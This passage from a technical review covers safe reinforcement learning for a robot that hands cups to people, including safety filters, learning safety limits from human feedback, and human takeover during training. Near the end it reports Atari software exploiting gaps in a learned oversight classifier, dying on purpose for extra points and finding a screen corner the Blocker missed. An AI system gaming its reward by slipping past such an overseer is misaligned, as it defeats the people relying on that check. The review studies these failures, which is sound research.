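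The third claim holds because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Suppose the arm can propose 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1 metre per second, only the two slower speeds are safe, and the filter turns the faster ones into 0.4. The four proposals produce only movements at 0.2 or 0.4, so the best proposal produces the best safe movement. The same reasoning applies in every state, so both processes have the same optimal values. The second claim also depends on the algorithm's usual conditions holding behind the filter, such as trying enough different actions.

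Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come almost to a stop without a collision. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs of each task. A second filter, based on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than each of two methods without a filter. The filtered policies earned final rewards at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, the simulating filter also made learning faster, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

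The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. Preparing the fallback policy took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for each task. The filter could also use the benchmark's own simulator to predict what each action would do. A handover robot would need an equally reliable model of the arm and the person.

### What if the reward is still changing?

The first claim holds for any sequence of policies, so changes in the reward don't affect safety. Engineers also only need to build the filter once, as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure states stay the same.

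The other two claims assume that the reward for each state and action doesn't change. Each time the software refits the reward, the learner faces a new task, and the theorem gives no bound on how much reward the robot loses while it adapts. Once the estimate settles, the claims apply again, but they guarantee the best safe behaviour only for the estimated reward, and that may not be the behaviour the person likes best.

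A limit on the remaining loss follows from these assumptions, although Oh and colleagues don't derive it. Suppose the estimated reward is wrong by at most e at every step. With discount factor γ, the errors over a whole run add up to at most

e + γ·e + γ²·e + … = e / (1 − γ)

The estimate can overrate the policy that the robot chooses by this amount and underrate the policy that the person would truly like best by the same amount. The robot's choice can therefore fall short of the true best by at most

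2·e / (1 − γ)

If the estimated reward has an error e of 0.01 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the loss is at most 2. When the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, that is at most 2% of the highest possible total, which is 100. With an error of 0.1, the loss could reach 20. If the learner stops within ε of the best policy for the estimated reward, the maximum loss grows by ε. The formula doesn't give the size of e, and a few dozen comparisons can't establish it for every situation.

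The filter makes the reward easier to learn in one respect, because the reward estimate only has to be accurate for safe actions. The estimate might wrongly give a high reward to a lunge towards someone's face, but the filter never lets the robot make that movement.

Comparisons don't set the zero point of a learned reward, but that also does no harm here. A filtered run never ends in failure, so adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes every policy's total equally. One of the unfiltered methods in the car experiment lacks this advantage because it ended each run at the first violation. That discourages violations only if continuing would have brought more reward. If a reward learned from comparisons happened to be −0.5 at every step, continuing forever would give a total of −50 at a discount factor of 0.99, while ending the run with a collision would give about 0, so the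 car would learn to crash.

### Which action gets the credit?

In the earlier example, the barrier filter reduces a proposed speed of 1 metre per second to 0.6 when there are 30 centimetres to spare. If the person approves of the resulting handover and the software logs the proposed action, it records the approval for 1 metre per second rather than 0.6.

This entry is harmless while the filter stays the same, because proposing 1 metre per second still produces the handover that the person liked. It becomes misleading once engineers loosen the filter. If they raise the rate α from 2 to 2.5 per second, the speed limit at that distance rises to 0.75 metres per second, and the arm immediately moves at that speed. The new speed may be safe, but the person has never tried it.

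*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying problem *action aliasing*: the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same action, so they all earn the same reward. In the example, every proposal of 0.6 metres per second or more leads to the same handover. An accurate *critic*, the part of the learning software that predicts the total reward of an action, therefore gives all these proposals the same value. Training on those values does not push the policy to lower its proposal from 1 to 0.6.

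Aliasing can also waste people's answers. If the software asks a person to compare handovers at 0.8 and 1 metre per second, the filter slows both to 0.6, and the person can only guess which was better. If the software then fits the reward model to the proposed speeds, the model will represent the person as indifferent between two speeds they never experienced. The software should therefore fit the model to the executed motion, which is what the person judged.

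The choice is less obvious for the policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes four ways to log a filtered step.

| What the software credits | Entry for the handover |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | 1 m/s earned the approval |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 1 m/s earned the approval minus a penalty |
| The executed action | 0.6 m/s earned the approval |
| Both | One entry for 1 m/s with the penalty and one for 0.6 m/s without it |

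Crediting the executed action is the most accurate, but the current policy didn't choose that action. According to the survey, crediting the executed action suits algorithms that can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, while crediting the proposed action suits algorithms that learn only from actions it did choose.

The penalty is often a weight w times the square of the correction. If w is 1 and the filter reduces the speed from 1 to 0.6 metres per second, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't change which safe behaviour is best, because a policy that proposes 0.6 directly gets the same handover without being penalised. The weight still affects learning, and the penalty has less effect if refitting the reward enlarges the differences between options.

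Markgraf and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 2 in four simulated tasks. With an algorithm that explores by choosing actions at random around an average, the penalty clearly improved results for a pendulum and a quadrotor, slightly improved them for a building's energy system, and slightly worsened them for a navigation task in which the best route passes close to obstacles. The navigation results may have worsened because random exploration near a limit keeps triggering the penalty even when the average proposed action is safe.

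The filter can also be built into the policy, so that the learning software calculates how each change in a proposal would change the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same as with an external filter. But with policies that don't choose at random, some training runs of the built-in version failed to converge, because changing an unsafe proposal often doesn't change the executed action. Adding penalty terms fixed this, and the improved version performed at least as well as a penalized policy with an external filter, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

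### What happens when the filter is removed?

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how much policies come to depend on a filter. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with a filter | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
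| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained with no protection. This is expected given the crediting problem, because steering towards an obstacle had never led to a collision during training with the filter.

The CBF-RL penalty has two parts. One measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the other grows with the size of the correction, up to a maximum of 1. For the arm that proposes 1 metre per second and moves at 0.6, these would be 0.4 and about 0.47. In the navigation task, CBF-RL multiplied their sum by 100, which would give a penalty of about 87. The robot received a reward of only 1 for reaching the goal and at most 20 per step for moving towards it, so a penalty this large strongly discourages proposals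 that the filter has to correct.

Most of the improvement without a filter seems to come from the penalty. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is too small to show that the filter also helped. The gap was wider when the researchers trained and tested the policies with random disturbances to the robot's motion, at 91.7% for the filter and penalty together and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter helped most clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

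Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it on hardware without a filter because position estimates on the real robot are noisy and computing power is limited. The humanoid avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty stumbled. However, in the navigation test the same training method still failed in about one layout in 14 without a filter. For a robot that hands cups to a person, the penalty is better used to reduce the number of corrections the filter makes than to replace the filter.

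### When the filter is too cautious

The barrier filter in the handover example isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it slows the arm sooner than necessary. With 30 centimetres to spare and the person's face still, an arm with the reaction time and braking limit given earlier could approach at about 0.9 metres per second and stop in time, but the filter limits it to 0.6. The robot can therefore learn only the best behaviour that the filter permits. If the person would prefer 0.8 metres per second, neither they nor the robot will discover this, because the robot can't try that speed.

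Frequent corrections by the filter don't reliably show that it is too strict for the person's taste. The policy may propose high speeds because the person likes faster handovers, or only because every proposal above the limit earns the same reward. Engineers can find out which by loosening the filter within proven limits and asking the person to compare the results.

### Stuck points

A filter can also keep the robot safe but stop it from finishing its task. Suppose the person holds out a hand on the far side of their face, and a simple controller always steers the cup straight towards the hand. At the 10-centimetre limit, the filter cancels the movement towards the face. The controller proposes no sideways movement, so the arm stays there indefinitely.

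Control engineers call this an *undesired equilibrium*. A small nudge frees the arm if the equilibrium is unstable, but if it is stable, the arm returns after a small nudge and also ends up there from a region of starting positions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the best policy for the filtered process would go around the face, although a controller designed without the filter may not.

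*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) tunes the controller and the filter together to remove stable points where the robot gets stuck before reaching its goal. At each update, the software simulates the motion from 512 random starting positions. It then adjusts the controller's gains, the filter's rate α and the weights that determine which safe command counts as closest to the controller's command, so as to bring the robot nearer to its goal. Every update keeps the controller stable when no filter is active, so engineers can stop the tuning at any time.

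In the hardest test, with five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were three stable stuck points before tuning. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting position. Some unstable stuck points are unavoidable. With this type of controller and a single round obstacle, the minimum is one.

All the tests simulated a point moving in a plane, without the motor limits or delays of a real arm. The method also requires a known goal, because the position and stability of the stuck points depend on the controller. If people's answers change where the robot should present the cup, new stuck points could appear, and engineers would have to tune the system again.

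### When the policy fights the filter

The policy may also keep proposing a blocked movement while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the robot shake. Engineers call this *chattering*. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, studied it in humanoid robots that copy a planned motion. If an obstacle blocks the planned path, the policy keeps commanding forward movement to close the gap between the robot's position and the plan. The filter's corrections can also disturb the robot's balance in ways that the policy never experienced in training.

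Their method, CoFiT, continues the policy's training with the filter switched on and makes three changes:

- The policy receives a description of the nearest constraint, including the distance to it, how fast the robot is approaching and which commands would move it away.
- It also receives a short history of these descriptions and of the filter's corrections.
- The reward includes penalties for large corrections, for proposals that break the barrier condition and for cases where the filter has to relax a constraint.

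Tests of the method used simulated household scenes and two existing motion-copying policies, TWIST2 and SONIC. The filter was active in every test, and the table shows the percentage of time the robot violated a constraint.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75% | 20.45% |
| With the filter only | 19.31% | 14.20% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.48% | 13.38% |
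| With the filter and constraint information | 5.01% | 12.40% |
| CoFiT | 1.71% | 11.27% |

CoFiT reduced violation time by 91% for TWIST2 and 21% for SONIC compared with training with the filter alone. For both policies, information about the constraints helped more than penalties did. A penalty discourages corrections in general, but a policy can't learn which way to move without information about which side of its path the obstacle is on.

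The theorem's first claim holds for every policy if the filter is valid, but the filter used here can relax one of its constraints when it finds no command that satisfies them all, and its model of the robot is imperfect. Violation time for TWIST2 with this filter ranged from under 2% to almost 24%, depending on how the policy had been trained. When a filter is imperfect in these ways, safety depends partly on the policy and therefore on the reward, so a learned reward that draws the robot towards a limit could cause more violations.

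On a real Unitree G1, the planned motion took the robot's hand into a protected zone around a basketball. With TWIST2, operators had to stop five of ten trials of the policy trained without the filter because the robot thrashed, but none of the ten trials with CoFiT. Time spent in the zone fell from 47% to 8%. The zone included a margin of about 4 centimetres, so entering it didn't always mean touching the ball. With SONIC, neither version needed an emergency stop, and time in the zone fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but the average position error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. The hardware trials didn't include a policy trained with the filter alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from what CoFiT adds to the filter.

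## What if the safety limit must also be learned from people?

A safety filter needs a constraint that software can calculate, such as the distance to a face or an obstacle. But nobody can calculate how close a handover came to frightening the seated person. If the limit depends on that person's judgement, the robot has to learn it from what they say. This is the hardest case in which a safety guarantee is still conceivable.

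The main difficulty is that the robot tends to get evidence of danger only when it causes harm. A force reading of 12 newtons shows that a handover stayed 8 newtons below the limit, and SafeOpt uses that margin to certify slightly faster speeds. A person who calls the same handover "fine" doesn't indicate how close it came to the limit. The next speed may make them flinch, and unless they seize the controls first, the robot finds out by trying it. Repetition helps only slowly. If ten handovers at one speed are all fine, the true share of frightening handovers at that speed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

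People's mistakes also do more damage when the safety limit is learned from them, because a wrong answer can change the limit as well as the reward. Suppose a handover is alarmingly fast, but the person approves it to be polite. Their answer raises the learned reward for that speed and loosens the learned limit on it, so the limit fails at a speed the robot is now encouraged to use.

### Ranking every crash below every success

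The simplest approach is to let people report crashes as well as preferences. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents a method called CrashPBO that does this. The user compares trials as usual and can also mark a trial as crashed. The paper defines a crash as any behaviour that the user doesn't want and the robot can recover from.

The software turns each crash report into *virtual comparisons*, which are answers that the person never gave but that follow from the report:

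- A crashed setting loses to every setting that has succeeded so far.
- A new successful setting beats every setting that has crashed so far.
- If both settings in a pair succeed, the software also records the person's actual preference.

A single crash can therefore lower a speed's estimated utility sharply. In the logit model from the earlier two-speed example, with uncorrelated speeds and a prior mean of 0, losing one comparison lowers a speed's estimated utility to −0.34. A crash after ten successes adds ten lost comparisons and lowers it to about −1.5. The rule that chooses the next trial, EUBO in these experiments, is then much less likely to pick that speed or its neighbours. CrashPBO changes only the data, so it works with any such rule and adds no settings for engineers to tune.

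Menn and colleagues first tested the method on artificial functions with one to eight parameters, where about half of all settings crashed. They compared each new setting with the best one so far. Crash feedback cut the average share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11% and slightly improved the final result.

That 63% reduction depends on how the pairs are chosen. When the plain method ran two new settings for each comparison, only 18% of its trials crashed, and crash feedback lowered that to 12%. Engineers who already use pairs of new settings can therefore expect to avoid only about a third of their crashes.

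The same tests included SafeOpt. When its statistical model matched the functions, SafeOpt rarely crashed, but it explored so little that its final results were no better than random search. On standard test functions that did not match the model, the assumptions behind its safety guarantee were false, and it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. Menn and colleagues trace those crashes to model settings chosen by rule of thumb, the practice that Fiedler and colleagues criticised. CrashPBO still crashed in about one trial in nine, and Menn and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety.

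They then tried it on three robots. Three members of their laboratory each tuned the backflip of a small quadcopter over 15 trials, by adjusting how long it climbed and how long it took to recover. They all began with settings that earlier experiments had shown to be reasonable. One ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes, all near the edges of the permitted range. A typical crashed trial took 75 seconds including the reset, and a successful one took 25.

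The second robot, a Furuta pendulum, had to swing its rod upright. A person tuned three settings over 20 trials with each method, and did the same after the researchers added a 5-gram weight.

| Failed swing-ups | CrashPBO | Preferences only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the weight | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| With the weight | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

CrashPBO failed least often in both rows, but each figure comes from a single run. Even if CrashPBO and plain preferences both had a 30% failure rate, their failure counts over 20 trials each would differ by four or more about 23% of the time. The result agrees with the larger set of artificial tests but would be weak evidence on its own.

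The third robot, the Mini Wheelbot, balances on a wheel while a person steers it. The user tuned four settings and reported 4 crashes in 20 trials on a figure-eight course and 3 in 20 on a ramp. All three crash reports from the ramp were complaints that the robot turned too slowly.

As those complaints show, a "crash" in this method is anything the user firmly rejects, so the learned curve treats a sluggish turn and a fall as the same kind of event. Like the combined curves of Benavoli and colleagues and of Cosner and colleagues, it cannot represent a speed that a person enjoys but that sometimes hurts them.

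Virtual comparisons also reinforce mistakes. On the pendulum, the same starting setting failed under one method and succeeded under another because the rod began in a slightly different state. CrashPBO would record such a setting as crashed after one unlucky trial, and every later success with another setting would add a virtual comparison against it. If a user failed to report a crash, CrashPBO would instead record a dangerous setting as a success, and every later crash with another setting would add a virtual comparison in its favor. Menn and colleagues describe their users' feedback as consistent and leave the effect of inconsistent feedback to future work.

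The method also needs at least one setting in the first pair to succeed. This is a much weaker requirement than a seed set, since the other setting may crash immediately.

### Which moment was unsafe?

In CrashPBO, each setting gets one verdict as a whole. A robot trained by reinforcement learning makes many decisions in each run, and an "unsafe" verdict on the run doesn't identify the decision that caused the danger. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses this problem. It assumes that engineers know the reward and the cost budget, but not which state-action combinations incur a cost.

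Between training rounds, an evaluator watches recorded runs, divided into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The software then gives every moment in the segment the same label. Many of those labels are wrong, because most of an unsafe handover may be harmless. The method relies on harmless moments also turning up in safe segments. For each kind of moment, it estimates

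chance of being safe = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

and assigns a cost of 1 if the result is below one half. Suppose that "arm halfway to the hand, moving slowly" appears in 20 safe handovers and 30 unsafe ones. The estimate is 40%, so the software wrongly marks a harmless moment as unsafe. A truly unsafe moment, by contrast, never appears in a segment that an attentive evaluator calls safe.

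If the evaluator's labels are correct, the learned cost may mark safe moments as unsafe, but not unsafe moments as safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget under the learned cost is then also within budget under the true cost. But the proof requires feedback on every state, including the dangerous ones, so the robot must already have visited them. And if the evaluator overlooks the danger in more than half of the segments that contain an unsafe moment, the learned cost marks that moment as safe.

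Longer segments save the evaluator work but make the learned cost more cautious. In the driving simulations, long segments were useless because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every full run would have earned the label "unsafe", and the software would have learned nothing. Chirra and colleagues therefore used a label for each step there, and also in tasks with small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly.

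To reduce the number of questions, the software requests feedback only on runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. This worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing those where the model was least certain, and the questions became less frequent as the policy stabilized. With this method, each question comes after the robot has already entered unfamiliar states.

A learned cost can at least reduce the number of these visits the next robot makes. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple simulated robot, then used it to train a four-legged one on the same navigation task without further feedback. The four-legged robot's average true cost was 37, within the budget of 40, compared with 41 when it trained with the true cost function. Engineers could learn about obstacles with a cheap machine first. This would work less well for a person's sense of threat, which may depend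 on the machine itself.

### Why a good ranking can overspend the budget

People find comparisons easier than labels, so it would be convenient to learn the cost from answers to "which of these two runs was safer?" Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, do this for a robot whose reward is known but whose cost function and budget are not. Comparisons cannot show where the limit lies, so they also collect a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each run. They treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary run that sits exactly on the limit. If the learned cost of that run is 0 and the learned cost of a real run is C, the model gives

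P(the run gets the label "safe") = 1 / (1 + e^C)

A model like this can rank and label every run correctly and still be wrong about whether a policy is within budget, because the budget limits the average cost, which depends on how bad the worst runs are. Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 1 per handover. Nine handovers have a cost of 0.5 each and the tenth has a cost of 10, so the average is 1.45. The learned costs might be −0.5 for each of the nine and 2 for the tenth. Their order and signs are correct, but their average is −0.25, which is below the learned limit of 0, so the software wrongly classifies the policy as within budget.

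Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because real costs often have a long tail of very bad runs. One collision tends to leave a robot where it collides again, but the standard comparison model spreads the learned costs roughly evenly on both sides of the middle. To correct this, they add a *dead zone*, so that during training the software pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above some positive value δ instead of just above 0. In the example, if this raised the tenth handover's learned cost from 2 to 5.5, the average would become 0.1 and the software would reject the policy.

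They compared the two models on three simulated navigation tasks in which every collision costs 1.

| Task | Budget | Final cost, standard model | Final cost, dead zone | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 85% | 87% |
| Push a box | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 84% | 86% |
| Press buttons | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 82% | 80% |

The standard model's final policies exceeded the true safety limit in every task, although their learned cost was close to the learned limit. On the button task, the standard model predicted people's safety labels more accurately than the other model, but its policies still exceeded the true limit by 27%. Accurate predictions of people's safety labels are therefore poor evidence that a learned limit will keep a robot within the true one.

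The same tests included Chirra and colleagues' method with labels for long stretches instead of single steps. On the goal task, it collected about a quarter as much reward as the dead-zone model, with a cost of only 8. Both results fit the cautious bias in their theory.

The proof about the dead zone shows only that the learned costs of unsafe runs will be higher than under the standard model, not that they will be high enough. A δ of 2 made the policies overcautious and a δ of 0.1 was too small, so the software adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, which requires fresh labels. When the cost model learned only from data collected in advance, the final cost on the goal task was 22.7, again over budget.

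### When people want different things

Robots in shared spaces get feedback from many people with different goals. One person likes fast handovers and another likes slow ones, but neither wants to be hit. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to identify what such people agree on. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared part that subtracts a large penalty K for anything unsafe.

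If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, whatever their personal goals. Suppose a handover has ten steps and personal rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step. The theorem then requires K to exceed 2 × 10 × 1 = 20. With K above 20, a single reward model fitted to unlimited answers from the whole crowd ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

However, that model also learns people's personal preferences. If people who like fast handovers give ten times as many answers as everyone else, the model rewards speed as well as safety. An engineer who adds it to the reward for a new task must choose its weight. In simulations, a low weight produced unsafe behaviour, and a high weight produced safe behaviour that failed at tasks the majority hadn't wanted.

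Lin and Brown therefore reuse behaviours instead of rewards. Their data records which answers came from the same person, but not what that person wanted. Their software infers a code for each person's goal and learns one behaviour per code. For a new task, a higher-level controller can only choose among these behaviours. Since each behaviour satisfied somebody who disliked danger, a combination of them should avoid danger too. This holds exactly if every behaviour is optimal for its code. Otherwise, the bound on violations grows with how far the behaviours are from optimal.

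On average across six simulated tasks, the two versions of the method committed 2% and 3% as many violations as a policy that ignored safety. They earned 92% and 93% as much reward as a method that knew the true safety rule. The simple weighted sum committed 5% as many violations and earned 82% as much reward. On a reaching task, however, one version of the method still committed 17% as many violations as the unsafe policy.

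When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, violations increased but task performance barely changed, so engineers who monitored only task performance would miss the problem. The method also assumes that everyone has the same safety limit. That is plausible for collisions, but much less so for the distance at which a robot arm becomes unnerving.

### Asking for the reason

When a person prefers one handover to another, an ordinary comparison doesn't show whether they found the other dangerous or merely slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask for the reason as well. Their users watched pairs of short clips from a car-racing game, reproduced by a learned simulator, and said whether each clip was safe. They said which clip they preferred only if they had judged both safe.

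The software stores each answer as a target probability. If one clip is safe and the other isn't, the target for the safe clip is 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is only 0.75. Under the logit model with a noise level of 1, a target p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). A gap of about 1.1 meets a target of 0.75, but no finite gap meets a target of 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips apart long after the model has learned which safe clip is more enjoyable.

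A driver trained on 500 answers with reasons, which took about 66 minutes to give, left the road significantly less often than drivers trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and scored lower than the best driver trained without reasons. Giving reasons added less than a second to the average answer.

The method also tolerated some kinds of error. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm, because those answers can only move the target between 0.25 and 0.75. Errors about pairs with an unsafe clip mattered far more. The driver coped when up to about 10% of those answers were wrong, but failed beyond 15%. A second person who labelled the same clips disagreed with the first on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest, not counting skipped questions. Those rates are encouraging, but leaving the road is easy to see, and people would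 probably disagree more about whether a robot arm seemed threatening.

Users judged each clip safe or unsafe, which would have been enough to set the limit, but the software discards part of this information. It gives a pair of unsafe clips a target of 0.5, the same as a pair of equally good safe ones. The software therefore learns a reward that favours safety rather than a constraint, and a large enough gain in speed can still outweigh a risk. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave each danger its own target. Lowering the targets for potholes and other cars from 1 to 0.98 nearly eliminated driving on grass but increased contact with both. Lowering only the target for other cars still increased contact with potholes, because collisions pushed the player's car into them.

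The four studies begin with different knowledge, and none of them tests a physical robot.

| Study | Assumed known | Harm during learning | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | The reward and the budget | No limit, and the first driving policies were highly unsafe | A script |
| Li and colleagues | The reward | No limit, with about 18 collisions per run halfway through training on the goal task | A script, with 20,000 answers per control task |
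| Lin and Brown | The new task's reward and a safety rule that everyone shares | None added in the main tests, but the data came partly from agents trained to ignore safety | Simulated people |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Recordings of past driving, including failures | None, because training used a learned simulator | Real people |

In each case, somebody or something has to behave unsafely before the learner can recognise danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging mild failures, such as having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. This would work for the force limit, using a dummy hand, but not for fear, because a dummy cannot report it.

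### Building a safe set from safe demonstrations

A robot can learn without failures if it learns what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. Chou and colleagues could infer a forbidden region only because they knew the demonstrator's cost function. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop that requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They assume that the demonstrations are safe and that the true cost is a weighted sum of known *features* (measurable properties of behaviour). The weights, the budget and the demonstrators' rewards can all be unknown.

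Suppose that discomfort during a handover depends on two features: the number of seconds the gripper spends near the face and the number of sudden stops. Three people demonstrate handovers that they consider safe, with these averages:

| Demonstrator | Seconds near the face | Sudden stops | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true cost is the number of seconds plus twice the number of stops, and the budget is 4. The robot knows neither. It can still work out that a mixture is safe. If it tosses a coin before each handover and copies either Ana or Ben, its averages are 2 seconds and 1 stop. For any weights w,

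cost of the mixture = w·(½·Ana + ½·Ben) = ½·(cost of Ana) + ½·(cost of Ben)

Both costs on the right are within the budget, so their average is too. The same holds for any proportions, any number of demonstrators and several budgets at once. A policy that nobody demonstrated is also within budget if its average features match those of some mixture, since its expected cost depends only on those averages.

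The safe set is therefore the triangle with the three demonstrations as its corners. A policy with 2 seconds and half a stop lies inside it and has a true cost of 3. A policy with 4 seconds and 2 stops lies outside it and has a true cost of 8. A robot that checked the features one at a time would still accept the second policy, because each of its values appears in some demonstration.

Once the robot has this triangle, it can maximize any reward within it. The triangle doesn't change if the person's answers change the reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that the set is safe even if the demonstrators perform their own tasks badly. If the demonstrators are nearly optimal and have varied goals, the set grows towards the true safe set as demonstrations accumulate. Tests in grid worlds and a driving simulator supported the approach, and the learned constraints carried over to new tasks.

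This is the most encouraging result for a limit that exists only in people's judgement, because the learner needs neither a reward nor an example of failure. However, people must give demonstrations before the robot explores, and the robot needs a good enough model of its own motion to predict a new policy's features. The triangle is also small if the demonstrations are alike. Enclosing any region takes at least one more demonstration than there are features, so ten features need at least eleven demonstrations.

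The guarantee also holds only on average, as in every constrained Markov decision process. A policy that behaves like Cleo half the time and has 4 seconds and 2 stops the other half averages 2 seconds and 1 stop, so it passes the test even though half of its handovers have twice the permitted cost. And if discomfort also depends on how far the cup tilts, which is not on the list of features, two policies at the same point in the triangle may cause different amounts of discomfort.

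### What a classifier error does to a learned barrier

Engineers would prefer a barrier that checks every command, to protect each individual handover. They can try to learn this barrier from labels. The obvious method is to train a classifier that is positive for safe states and negative for dangerous ones, then use it as the function h in a barrier filter.

A learned h can classify every state correctly and still let the arm move too fast to stop in time. Suppose h equals 1 until the gripper is 1 centimetre from the limit, then drops steeply and crosses zero at the limit. The filter restricts only how fast h falls, so it allows any speed where h is flat. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, the filter starts to slow it 1 centimetre before the limit, but the arm needs 35 centimetres to stop with the reaction time and braking limit used earlier. *Learning Control Barrier Functions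 from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes the barrier condition in the training, and proves that the learned h is valid if the demonstrations cover the safe region densely enough.

*Latent safety filters* use labels for a different calculation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced them in 2025 for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as spilling the contents of a bag. A learned model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers z and predicts how each action changes them. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative for failures. The software then works backwards to give every state a value:

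V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V that any action can reach next }

A negative value means that failure has happened or is unavoidable. The filter intervenes when an action would lead to such a state. In hardware tests, such filters stopped a robot arm from spilling a bag and from knocking over objects in a cluttered scene.

Suppose the arm carries a cup of tea. Spilled tea has a value of −1. A cup that is tipping too fast to save also gets −1, because every action leads to a spill. A slightly tilted cup gets +1, because the arm can still straighten it, and the filter blocks any action that would tip it further. If the classifier misses clear liquid on a pale table and gives the spill +1, the tipping cup also gets +1, and the filter doesn't intervene at any point before the spill. If the classifier instead labels a harmless state as a failure, the filter blocks every action that leads to that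 state. The robot then never delivers the cup if all routes to the person's hand pass through it.

The share of errors on a test set also understates the danger, because a robot that maximizes reward doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 possible handovers are dangerous and the classifier misses 1% of those, so that it permits five dangerous handovers. If the learned reward favours speed and the fastest handovers are the dangerous ones, the highest-rated handover that the classifier permits is one of those five, and the robot would choose it every time.

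Errors are most likely in situations that the training data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) measures how uncertain the learned model is about its predictions and treats very uncertain states as failures. This keeps the arm near situations that resemble its recordings, much as a seed set keeps SafeOpt near known settings. The method cannot correct mistakes that the model is confident about. For example, a frightening handover may appear many times in the recordings because a polite person called it fine, and the model may then confidently judge it safe.

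## Can people keep exploration safe by stepping in, or by judging simulated behaviour?

A person can stop a robot from doing something that no classifier recognises as dangerous, and much real-robot learning now relies on this. Someone watches every trial and takes over the controls before harm occurs, and the robot then learns from what they did. This can make accidents much rarer, but nobody can put a probability on the remaining risk. People also take over for many reasons besides danger. Researchers have also tried having people judge simulated behaviour, so that the robot learns its reward before it moves. The judging is then harmless, but the robot's later safety depends on the quality of the simulator.

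### From blocking actions to learning from takeovers

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human intervention on software learning three Atari games. For 4.5 hours, a human supervisor watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. An action counted as catastrophic if the supervisor would never accept it, even at the start of training, so merely poor moves were allowed. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the supervisor's decisions and oversaw another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

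Under supervision, the software learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without causing any catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without supervision. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames. Dying at the right moment let the character repeat an easy level for extra points, so any death that the Blocker missed could earn a reward. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the software discovered that it could get killed by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. As with the learned filters in the previous section, maximizing reward led the software to the Blocker's errors.

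Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much supervision a Blocker needs:

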